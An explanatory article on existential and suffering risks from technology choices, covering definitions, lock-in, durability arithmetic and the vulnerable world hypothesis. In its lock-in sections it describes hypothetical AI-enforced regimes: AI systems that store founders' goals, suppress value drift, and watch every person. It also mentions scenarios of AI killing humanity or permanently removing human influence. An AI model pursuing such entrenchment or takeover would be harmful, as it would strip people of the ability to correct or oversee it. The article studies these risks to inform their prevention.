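# Permanent loss of potential and large-scale suffering as long-run stakes of technology choices

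## What permanent loss of potential and large-scale suffering mean

Philosophers and risk researchers use the concepts of existential risk and suffering risk to describe how badly the long-run future could go. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of permanently losing most of the value the future could have held, whether or not anyone dies. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Both ideas come up mostly in discussions of powerful technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its standard definition, thinks most of the largest existential risks come from future breakthroughs in people's ability to manipulate the world or their own biology.

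A technology choice is a decision about whether, when, in what order or on what terms people develop and release a technology. One example is the decision to test the first atomic bomb. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but the people deciding did not know it for certain, and for Bostrom that uncertainty is enough to make something a risk in the sense that matters to a decision. The risk from a technology also depends on who has access to it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that nuclear weapons happen to need a rare and expensive ingredient. If anyone could have made one cheaply, and no defence had been available, civilisation might not have lasted.

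Nobody who makes such a choice knows which future will follow, so much of the literature uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives. When the stakes are enormous, tiny changes in probability matter a great deal. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 lives lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

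Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides it into a moral claim, that future beings matter and may vastly outnumber those alive now, and a practical claim, that people today can predictably do them some good. A person can accept the moral claim and doubt the practical one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong version of longtermism, which holds that long-run effects are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. Using the concepts of p-risk and s-risk does not require accepting the strong version, since a person may agree that some future would be a catastrophe and still put present needs first.

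### Three definitions of existential risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity, meaning the victims either die or suffer damage that permanently and radically limits what their lives can be. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

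Bostrom then lists four ways this could happen, with names inspired by a line by T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", a sudden disaster kills everyone. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings. A "shriek" is a posthuman society that achieves only an extremely small part of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that slowly and permanently loses the things people value. So from the start, the concept included futures in which nobody dies early.

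Most authors now quote Bostrom's 2013 definition, under which an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic ...". Bostrom includes "premature" because physics will eventually end everything, and he counts a civilisation that realises a good part of its potential before dying with the universe as a success. The word "desirable" makes the value judgement explicit. He also redefines the four classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good shape and come to ruin afterwards.

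Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that the world realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly put this right. His example is a world in which machines replace people and run a rich, capable economy but have no conscious experience, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth.

"Humanity" in these definitions extends beyond the biological species. Descendants very different from present humans could carry its potential forward, and Bostrom even suggests that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. Many people would be glad to see it prevented. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions based on lost value rest on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. This objection counts against particular judgments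 about what is desirable, which are a large part of the dispute over biotechnology. It seems weaker against the idea of permanent loss itself, because someone who values tradition, justice or the natural world can also picture losing most of it for good.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, and includes cases where some minor kinds of flourishing survive or a remote chance of recovery remains. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes specifying "the vast majority" of potential in the definition, so that nobody reads it as total destruction. Ord also dates a catastrophe by its point of no return, so if a decision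 this decade makes a disaster two centuries from now unavoidable, the catastrophe happens this decade.

Recent work on AI still uses much the same idea. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) applies "existential AI risk" to outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential, and reserves "AI extinction risk" for human extinction. Its list of endpoints includes the permanent loss of human influence, which can begin without an acute disaster.

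### A civilisation stuck at 5%

A civilisation could be peaceful, healthy and prosperous, with mostly content people, and last as long as the laws of physics allow, yet never achieve more than 5% of the value it could have achieved. This could happen if its founders fixed its institutions so firmly that no later generation could change them, an example of what the literature calls lock-in.

Someone who equates existential catastrophe with extinction would not count this case as one. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition it does count, probably as a "shriek". Under his 2013 definition it is a flawed realisation if the civilisation has mature technology, and a form of permanent stagnation if its technology levelled off early.

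Ord's scheme has more trouble classifying this world. He describes dystopia as a world "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", but the inhabitants of this one would be unlikely to describe it that way. Elsewhere, he accepts that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition, locking in the present would be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the damage to the rest of its life may already be done.

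One contributor to the online discussion *How would you define existential risk* doubts that people's estimates of the risk would change much if the definition required a loss of 99% of potential rather than 75%. That must be right for extinction, which meets either threshold. But it is not right for a civilisation that survives in comfort and falls far short of its potential, because a 95% loss would count under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

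### Lost value, lost expected value and lost potential

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions of this kind and asks exactly what is lost in an existential catastrophe. The answers differ for the civilisation stuck at 5% once outcomes are given numbers. If immediate, painless extinction scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 100, the stuck civilisation scores 5.

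One definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether an event qualifies then depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose humanity settles into a future with a value of 5. That is a loss of nearly all the value if history was otherwise heading for 80, but a gain if it was heading for extinction, and nobody can be sure at the time which it was. The definition also has odd results. Helping a stranger across the road may change which people are later born and so lead to a permanent tyranny a century later, in which case the good deed was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless, because nobody could have foreseen it and nobody has reason to spend money on preventing it.

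Another answer is expected value. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event and X for immediate, painless extinction. Simplified, her condition for C to be an existential catastrophe is

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the expected value of the future stood at 20 before the event, because extinction and mediocrity were both serious possibilities. Settling permanently at 5 forfeits 15 of those 20 points, or three quarters, which is a catastrophe at the 50% bar and falls short at the 90% bar. Had expectations stood at only 8, the loss would be three eighths and would reach neither. A pessimist about the future therefore has less reason to fear a technology that guarantees a 5% world. That sounds perverse at first, but it seems the right way to think for someone who has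 to choose between real options, none of which is the best achievable future.

The third answer is potential, the word Bostrom and Ord use. It could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. In that sense, the stuck civilisation falls from 100 to 5, however pessimistic anyone was beforehand. But that result depends on escape being impossible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. Since the best future can still happen, this definition implies that no potential has been lost, which cannot be right. The same 1% chance barely raises the expected value. Even if escape led straight to the best future, the stuck civilisation would rise only from 5 to 5.95.

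Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. On this reading, a civilisation that stays at 5% out of complacency has lost no potential, because it could still choose to do better. Greaves rejects this reading too, because many of the scenarios people fear are frightening because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. The remaining reading is equivalent to expected value, and she would drop the word "potential" from the official definition.

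She adds that the loss must be permanent and that the event must cause it, not merely reveal it. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and its subjects find out years later. The discovery destroys their hopes, but the catastrophe was the takeover. Similarly, a laboratory test that exposes a fatal flaw in a technology already in use lowers everyone's estimate of the future without making the future worse.

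Greaves's benchmark works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views about creating happy lives deny. She acknowledges this and leaves people who hold those views to choose another benchmark.

### P-risk, failed continuation and o-risk

"P-risk" is a rare label, and no work seems to have coined it. Most authors write "existential risk" for the same thing, but "p-risk" is less likely to be confused with extinction. People often say "existential risk" when they mean extinction, which Convergence Analysis complains about.

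Several related terms partly overlap with these concepts. The online essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* explains that "failed continuation" is an existential catastrophe that humanity survives, so extinction and failed continuation together make up all of p-risk. "Disappointing future" is a looser term, suggesting a world that escapes extinction, collapse and tyranny but still falls well short of what it might have been. In *Liam Robins's Quick takes*, Robins (2026) knew of no term for the risk of a merely okay future and proposed "o-risk". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "i-risk" for a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose.

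An o-risk is not necessarily a p-risk. A future that achieves 60% of its potential is much worse than the best possible one, but it still has most of the value. The 5% civilisation is an example of both an o-risk and a p-risk. Whether an i-risk is also a p-risk depends on how much of a life's value comes from having a purpose.

O-risk is about good things that never come to exist. One reader asked Robins whether an o-risk was just an s-risk on a smaller scale, but the two are different, because the 5% civilisation might contain no serious suffering at all.

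### How much suffering makes an s-risk

The Foundational Research Institute's talk *S-risks* (2017) gives the usual definition of an s-risk, which is a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly more than Earth has seen so far. The institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, has since changed the wording to "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway.

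Lukas Gloor, who used to work there, gave the reasons in a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. A utopia that fills a galaxy might have so many inhabitants that their occasional headaches add up to more than all the suffering in Earth's history. Calling that future an s-risk sounded like wanting to prevent the utopia, and it put readers off.

Other sources set the threshold for an s-risk differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses all suffering in human history as its benchmark, which is a much lower bar if animal suffering counts. A researcher who answered the forum post *Question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks* uses "s-risk" only when the suffering is astronomical and great enough to make the value of the whole future negative. By that definition, the headaches are clearly not an s-risk, and neither is a far worse world if its happiness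 outweighs its misery.

The newer institute definition also has a drawback. It compares suffering with what one expects, so a forecaster who already expects a great deal of suffering needs to see even more before an outcome counts. The fixed comparison with Earth's past is cruder, but people who disagree about the future can still apply it in the same way, and the word "severe" already helps exclude the headaches.

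*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018, Center for Reducing Suffering) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of activities that people want for other reasons. DiGiovanni's examples are running detailed simulations of evolution and exploiting digital minds (minds that run on computers and might have experiences) for large-scale computation. Factory farming is the nearest thing to a precedent. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, though hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer.

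Agential s-risks are those in which an agent causes suffering deliberately. The agent might be an AI system, or a cruel or vengeful ruler with powerful technology. But the agent need not be cruel. The 2017 talk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He wants her obedience, but he inflicts the suffering on purpose, so doing the same on a vast scale would be an agential s-risk that a policy aimed only at sadists would not cover.

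Natural s-risks arise from processes that no agent starts, such as those that cause wild animals to suffer on Earth today. Human choices matter to these risks mainly through neglect, when a civilisation could relieve such suffering but does not make it a priority. The distinction between natural and incidental s-risks is slight. If settlers took wildlife to other planets without considering how the animals would live, DiGiovanni would class the result as incidental, even though the animals would suffer in the same ways.

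### Where the two risks overlap

S-risks are related to existential risks but are not a subclass of them, as a few cases are enough to show. Some writers treat them as a subclass, and others discuss the two as if they were unrelated.

| Future | Permanent loss of most value? | Suffering far beyond Earth's past? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies early and painlessly | Yes | No |
| A contented civilisation stuck at 5% | Yes | No |
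| A galaxy one quarter suffering, three quarters happy | Depends on the weight of suffering | Yes |
| A permanent hell | Yes | Yes |
| Vast torture that ends within two centuries | No | Yes |
| A world tyranny that falls after ten years | No | No |

Painless extinction is the clearest case of permanent loss of potential without suffering. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe because his definition does not require the outcome to be bad all things considered. Under some theories of value, such an extinction would be fairly benign. But if an AI system killed everyone and then ran enormous numbers of simulations containing sentient beings, the outcome would involve both permanent loss of potential and large-scale suffering.

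The mixed galaxy comes from the Foundational Research Institute, which introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks and then conceded that this future might be an exception. People can agree on every fact about that future and still disagree about whether it is a p-risk, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose each happy quarter of the galaxy is worth 1, so that a wholly happy galaxy would be worth 4. If a suffering quarter is worth minus 1, the mixed galaxy, with three happy quarters and one suffering quarter, is worth 2. Half the achievable value is lost, which is at most a borderline p-risk. If suffering weighs three times as heavily as happiness, the total is 0 and all the achievable value is lost. And if no civilisation could have filled a galaxy without some such suffering, the mixed galaxy may be the best achievable outcome, in which case an s-risk has come true without any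 loss of potential.

A permanent hell raises no such doubt, but describing it as lost potential obscures how bad it is. On the earlier scale, extinction scores 0 and the expected value is 20, so extinction loses 20 points. A hell that scores minus 100 loses 120, six times as much, yet a definition based only on whether most of the value is lost puts both in the same category.

Suffering on that scale could also end. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, keeps them in unrelieved torment, and then dies. His victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 life goes on as before. The loss of expected value could be as great as that from extinction. Greaves regards the case as unrealistic, but uses it to explain why a definition of existential catastrophe might require permanence. Under such a definition, the sadist's century would not count as an existential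 catastrophe, although it would be the kind of outcome that the term "s-risk" covers.

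## Testing whether a technology's effects would last

Most effects of a technology choice end within a century. For example, a patent expires, a rival copies the invention, or a new government repeals the law. An assessor who suspects a p-risk therefore has to check first whether the effect would still matter after several centuries. The same check is relevant to s-risks, because suffering that nobody can stop keeps accumulating.

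Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets three conditions for an effect of this kind: (1) it could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently, (2) it lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and (3) it changes how good or bad one should expect the far future to be. An effect can meet one condition and fail another. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that someone who shines a laser into the sky can predict where some of the light will be in a billion years, but this effect fails the third condition because the light benefits nobody. A discovery that several laboratories were about to make fails the first condition, however much it changes the world.

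### Lock-in and path-dependence

Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because a society's rulers might keep it the same for a million years while remaining able to change it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, instead defines the term by uncertainty. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if people had good reason before then to be unsure how it would turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Extinction is one example of lock-in under this definition. One drawback, which Finnveden and his co-authors admit, is that the definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same class as a society that has thought for so long that it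 is unlikely to change its mind.

Path-dependence is broader, since an early event can affect where things end up even if nothing stays fixed. Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). MacAskill thinks either regime might change dramatically over time, but that which one came first could still make a lasting difference. An assessor who looks only for institutions that stay fixed will miss cases like this. Such cases are also harder to establish, because the assessor has to show that two changing histories would not eventually converge.

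### What a yearly risk adds up to

If a regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If its yearly chance of ending is 0.001%, it has about a 99% chance of lasting that long.

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
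| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

During the first century, a regime with a 0.1% yearly risk of ending looks much like one with a 0.001% risk. Even the regime with the 0.001% risk will almost certainly be gone in a million years, so a claim about the whole future of civilisation requires an even lower yearly risk.

No track record could justify the 0.001% figure. To be 95% confident of it, one would need to observe such regimes for about 300,000 years in total without a failure. The United States constitution has lasted for more than two centuries, but even if regimes had a 1% risk of failing each year, about one in twelve would survive for 250 years. Justifying the figure therefore requires listing what has ended regimes in the past and showing that each cause would disappear.

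Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why regimes and their values have not lasted. Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors want different things. New technologies help new values spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. And people inside the state rebel, sometimes with help from the army meant to suppress them.

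Removing most of these causes is not enough. If each contributes a quarter of the 1% yearly risk, a technology that removes three of them leaves a risk of 0.25% a year, and the regime still has only an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Some causes may also matter less than they seem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

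An assessor will rarely be sure that the argument about causes is right. Suppose she gives it a 1% chance of being right, in which case the yearly risk is 0.001%, and otherwise assumes a yearly risk of 1%. The regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 1%. This is far below the 99% she would get if she were sure of the argument, but more than 200 times the original 0.004%. Tarsney notes that the longer something survives, the more likely it is that its yearly risk was low all along. A small chance that the regime is durable therefore accounts for nearly all of its expected long-run effect.

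### How the usual causes of change could disappear

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has constantly changed, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually leaves the ball in one slot. He describes several developments that could make civilisation settle into one state.

A global concentration of power would remove foreign rivals. A world dictator might still step down or change his mind, so the future would not be completely settled, but he would never have to listen to critics. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize this much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Concentrated power could therefore lead to an s-risk as well as a p-risk.

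Space settlement could make a division of power permanent even without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first holds one can keep it indefinitely. The rule for allocating them would then decide who controls nearly all the resources within reach. The strongest groups at the time would win under "finders keepers", and the richest would win at an auction. Later owners could trade, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. MacAskill thinks settlement could become possible soon after AI speeds up technological progress, because sending small, very fast probes to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The assumption about defence is doubtful, because star systems would have to remain defensible against every weapon anyone ever invents. Castles and trenches also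 favoured defenders until somebody found a way past them.

A regime run by immortal beings would not face the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Life extension might have a similar effect for biological rulers, but Sandberg's figure of four years suggests that it would add little unless other threats to the regime were also removed.

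Mortal rulers could get the same result by designing the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. People in such a dictatorship would sincerely support it, so it would hardly need to watch them. A democracy could stop changing in the same way. If moral progress depends partly on young people growing up with different views from their parents, a society that passes on its values perfectly will also pass on its moral mistakes.

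People might also make their own beliefs and values permanent. With precise enough control over the brain, or over the code of a digital mind, a religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and a party loyalist could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, would have no motive to undo the choice. Such changes affect the long run only if the people who make them also hold power for a very long time, so they mostly add to the danger from immortal rulers.

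### How an institution could store, copy and enforce a goal

AI-enforced institutions are the most thoroughly developed of MacAskill's mechanisms. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and conceded that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later wrote such a report, in which they assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

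The argument begins with storage. Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands its founders' goals and consult it whenever a new dilemma came up. Digital error correction would keep the record intact. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1% chance of being wrong at the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of an error is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. The calculation works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer would destroy every copy on it, so the institution would also spread its copies across the Earth and later across space.

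AI systems that run an institution have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn could shift their values even if the original values are stored perfectly and every computer works flawlessly. Finnveden and colleagues call this drift and suggest several remedies. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and have them debate and vote. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had worked longer. The institution could ban any argument that kept leading the systems away from their original values. A very cautious institution could stop all progress in philosophy and technology, which might protect its values but leave it unable to escape Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

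All this requires AI systems that pursue the intended goal, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution seeking permanence would face an easier problem than AI developers do today. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and wasteful methods of checking them because it could forbid competitors.

On enforcement, Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Its loyal AI systems could far outnumber people, so it could assign one to watch each person, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt it would need to. Natural disasters pose little threat to such an institution. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or roughly 0.0001% a year, and an AI civilisation could use nuclear power to survive a decade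 without sunlight. An alien civilisation might be strong enough to intervene, but probably not for billions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain about alignment and drift. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Copying seems to be a weaker protection than they suggest, because it guards against random damage but every copy has the same design flaws. They make a related point when they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about defence, since one hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised. A yearly risk of 0.001% is believable for an institution that has solved all these problems and has no rivals, but much less believable for one that is still working towards that position.

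### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not have to solve these problems all at once. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period in power gives them enough time to secure a longer one.

Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each. Seven periods cover 1,270 years, and the leaders have a 48% chance of surviving them all. Seventeen periods cover 1.3 million years, and the chance falls to 17%. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the leaders have about an 81% chance of never losing power. To stay in power indefinitely, they have to keep getting better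 at surviving, faster than new threats appear.

Finnveden and colleagues add that such a process could start without a plan for permanence. Leaders could increase stability a little at a time and decide later what they wanted to preserve. Rapid AI-driven change would give even leaders with modest aims a reason to begin, since they might need much stronger institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. MacAskill similarly argues that a government might introduce surveillance to prevent attacks with biological weapons and then find it useful for other purposes.

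The point of no return may therefore come long before the technology that makes a regime permanent. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to be an example. Their constitution has preserved liberal values for some 250 years. If the United States leads in superintelligence and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders will have shaped the very long run without having that technology themselves.

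### Whether effects wash out

The main objection is that the effects of present actions fade, or "wash out", over long enough periods. Many people who make it treat extinction as the one exception. Tarsney built a model to test how much fading a long-run project can survive. In simplified form, the expected value of the project is

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

The project raises the chance of some better state of the world by p. At time t, that state is better than the alternative by v(t) a year. The rate r is the expected number of events each year that would wipe out the difference, and e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t. Tarsney measures t from a point 1,000 years from now.

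His example compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Spending it on preventing pandemics, he assumes, would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. Spending it on public health in poor countries would add 10,000 years of healthy life. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, the pandemic project is the better use of the money if humanity settles space and r is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.0000012% a year, or one event in 83 million years. The threshold is much higher with space settlement because the settled volume grows with the cube of time. Over part of the range, a tenfold cut in r makes the pandemic project about ten thousand times as valuable.

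Tarsney thinks the true rate could well be below the higher threshold. But in the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), he notes that academic estimates of near-term existential risk generally imply at least 0.01% a year, which is close to that threshold. His assumptions about p are deliberately pessimistic. If the project reduced risk by one in ten billion, and an Earth-bound civilisation were a hundred times as valuable as today's, the threshold for r would be about 0.6% a year. Uncertainty about all these figures raises the project's expected value enormously, though mostly through tiny probabilities of vast payoffs. The model therefore does not show that effects wash out, and its results depend heavily on a rate that nobody can measure.

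A difference disappears if the better state ends or if the world would have reached that state anyway. The rate r covers both events, but people who assess technology can easily forget the second. Imagine a regime with a 0.001% chance of ending each year, in a world that would otherwise have had a 1% chance each year of falling under a similar regime. After 1,000 years the regime probably still exists, but there is only about a 0.004% chance that its early start still makes any difference.

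Even extinction may be reversible in this sense. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth died, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Someone who expected those civilisations to be as good as a human one might value preventing extinction, for example, 75% less than before. Extinction would then be one lasting effect among several.

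Some changes in history have lasted, and others have been reversed. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 had a more lasting effect. It killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Yet the Reformation, helped by the printing press, later broke the religious unity that the crusaders had fought for. Persecutors have sometimes destroyed a movement permanently, but they have been much less successful at controlling what came afterwards.

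Lasting effects are also hard to predict. Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and shorter-range forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. People may foresee that an effect will last without being able to tell whether it will be good. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could become locked in but doubt that concern for the distant future will be among them while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They also argue that accidental effects tend to be harmful, because harming is easier than benefiting. If they are right, assessors have reason to worry about lasting effects that nobody intended.

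### Signs of a lasting effect

An assessor can usually name what will end a temporary effect, such as an expiry date, an ageing ruler or a competitor two years behind. Failing to think of anything is weak evidence of permanence, since nobody in 1229 could have named the printing press as a future cause of change. The evidence is much stronger if the technology removes a known cause of change. For example, a weapons ban that relies on human inspectors ends when a government expels them, but a ban built into the goals of every country's military AI, with no procedure for repeal, does not have that weakness.

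An effect may also last because the people who could reverse it come to want it. When Mary I restored Catholicism in England, many of her subjects remained Protestant and waited for her to die. A ruler who could design his subjects would have no such opponents, so a technology that shapes people's wishes deserves more suspicion than one that only frustrates them.

An assessor should also ask where the world would be in fifty years if the choice were not made. If others would have developed the same technology by then, the choice only gives somebody a head start. Most head starts fade. The exceptions let the leader take something latecomers can never get, such as the nearest star systems, or gain a military advantage large enough to stop them from catching up.

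Finally, a temporary power may let its holders control whether it is renewed. An emergency surveillance system with a ten-year limit will probably be temporary if an independent legislature has to renew it and could shut it down. But the limit offers little protection if the agency that runs the system can use it against the legislators.

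## Tracing how a technology's distribution could cause either outcome

An effect can last a million years without doing harm. Whether it leads to a p-risk or an s-risk often depends on how the technology spreads, so an assessor needs a second test that covers how many people or organisations will hold the technology, who they are, when and on what terms each group will get it, and which of the beings it affects have no say.

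Machines that make DNA to order are one example. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA as a service, so that nobody else needs a machine. If a million biologists each own a machine, the technology has a million holders, meaning people who can use it without anyone's permission. Ordering the same DNA from five companies that can refuse suspicious requests would reduce the number of holders to five. It is easier to require screening before laboratories buy their own machines than to take the machines away afterwards. Whoever owns the machines, the people who would catch a disease made with such DNA have no say.

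A technology's distribution can go wrong in five ways. Too many people may get the technology, or too few. It may arrive before whatever would make it safe. Someone may permanently withhold a valuable technology. Or one group may get the benefits while another bears the harm.

### Too many holders

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination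 problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. The world might still recover from this, so the hypothesis could be true without any p-risk. Bostrom mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes.

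Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret, because other physicists would rediscover it, and they could not realistically confiscate all the world's glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would be willing to use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

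A simple formula shows how the number of holders affects the risk. If each of n holders has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies the same reasoning over many years to estimate how long a civilisation would survive once thousands or millions of individuals could end it. The results below assume that p is one in a million.

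| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Practically 100% |

These figures are right only if the holders act independently, p is the same for all of them and never changes, and a single use is enough to cause the catastrophe. The formula also leaves out failed attempts, which might alert the police or prompt better defences.

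Dropping the assumption of independence can change the risk substantially. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology cannot cause a catastrophe and a 10% chance that it can, with p equal to one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million. With 100 holders the yearly risk is still 0.01%, but with a million it is 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that all of them are harmless. Differences between holders can instead raise the risk. If one of the million is certain to act and the others never would, the average is again one in a million, but the risk is 100%. Screening would then achieve far more than reducing the number of holders, if somebody could identify the dangerous one.

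Nobody has a track record from which to estimate p, so the formula is more useful for comparing ways of distributing a technology than for forecasting, though even the comparisons need care. According to the formula, halving the number of holders from a million cuts the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. Bostrom considers a similar step, halving the apocalyptic residual, and thinks it would more plausibly reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might allow one person to kill a million people, or everyone alive. That range spans about four orders of magnitude, of which a halving covers only 0.3.

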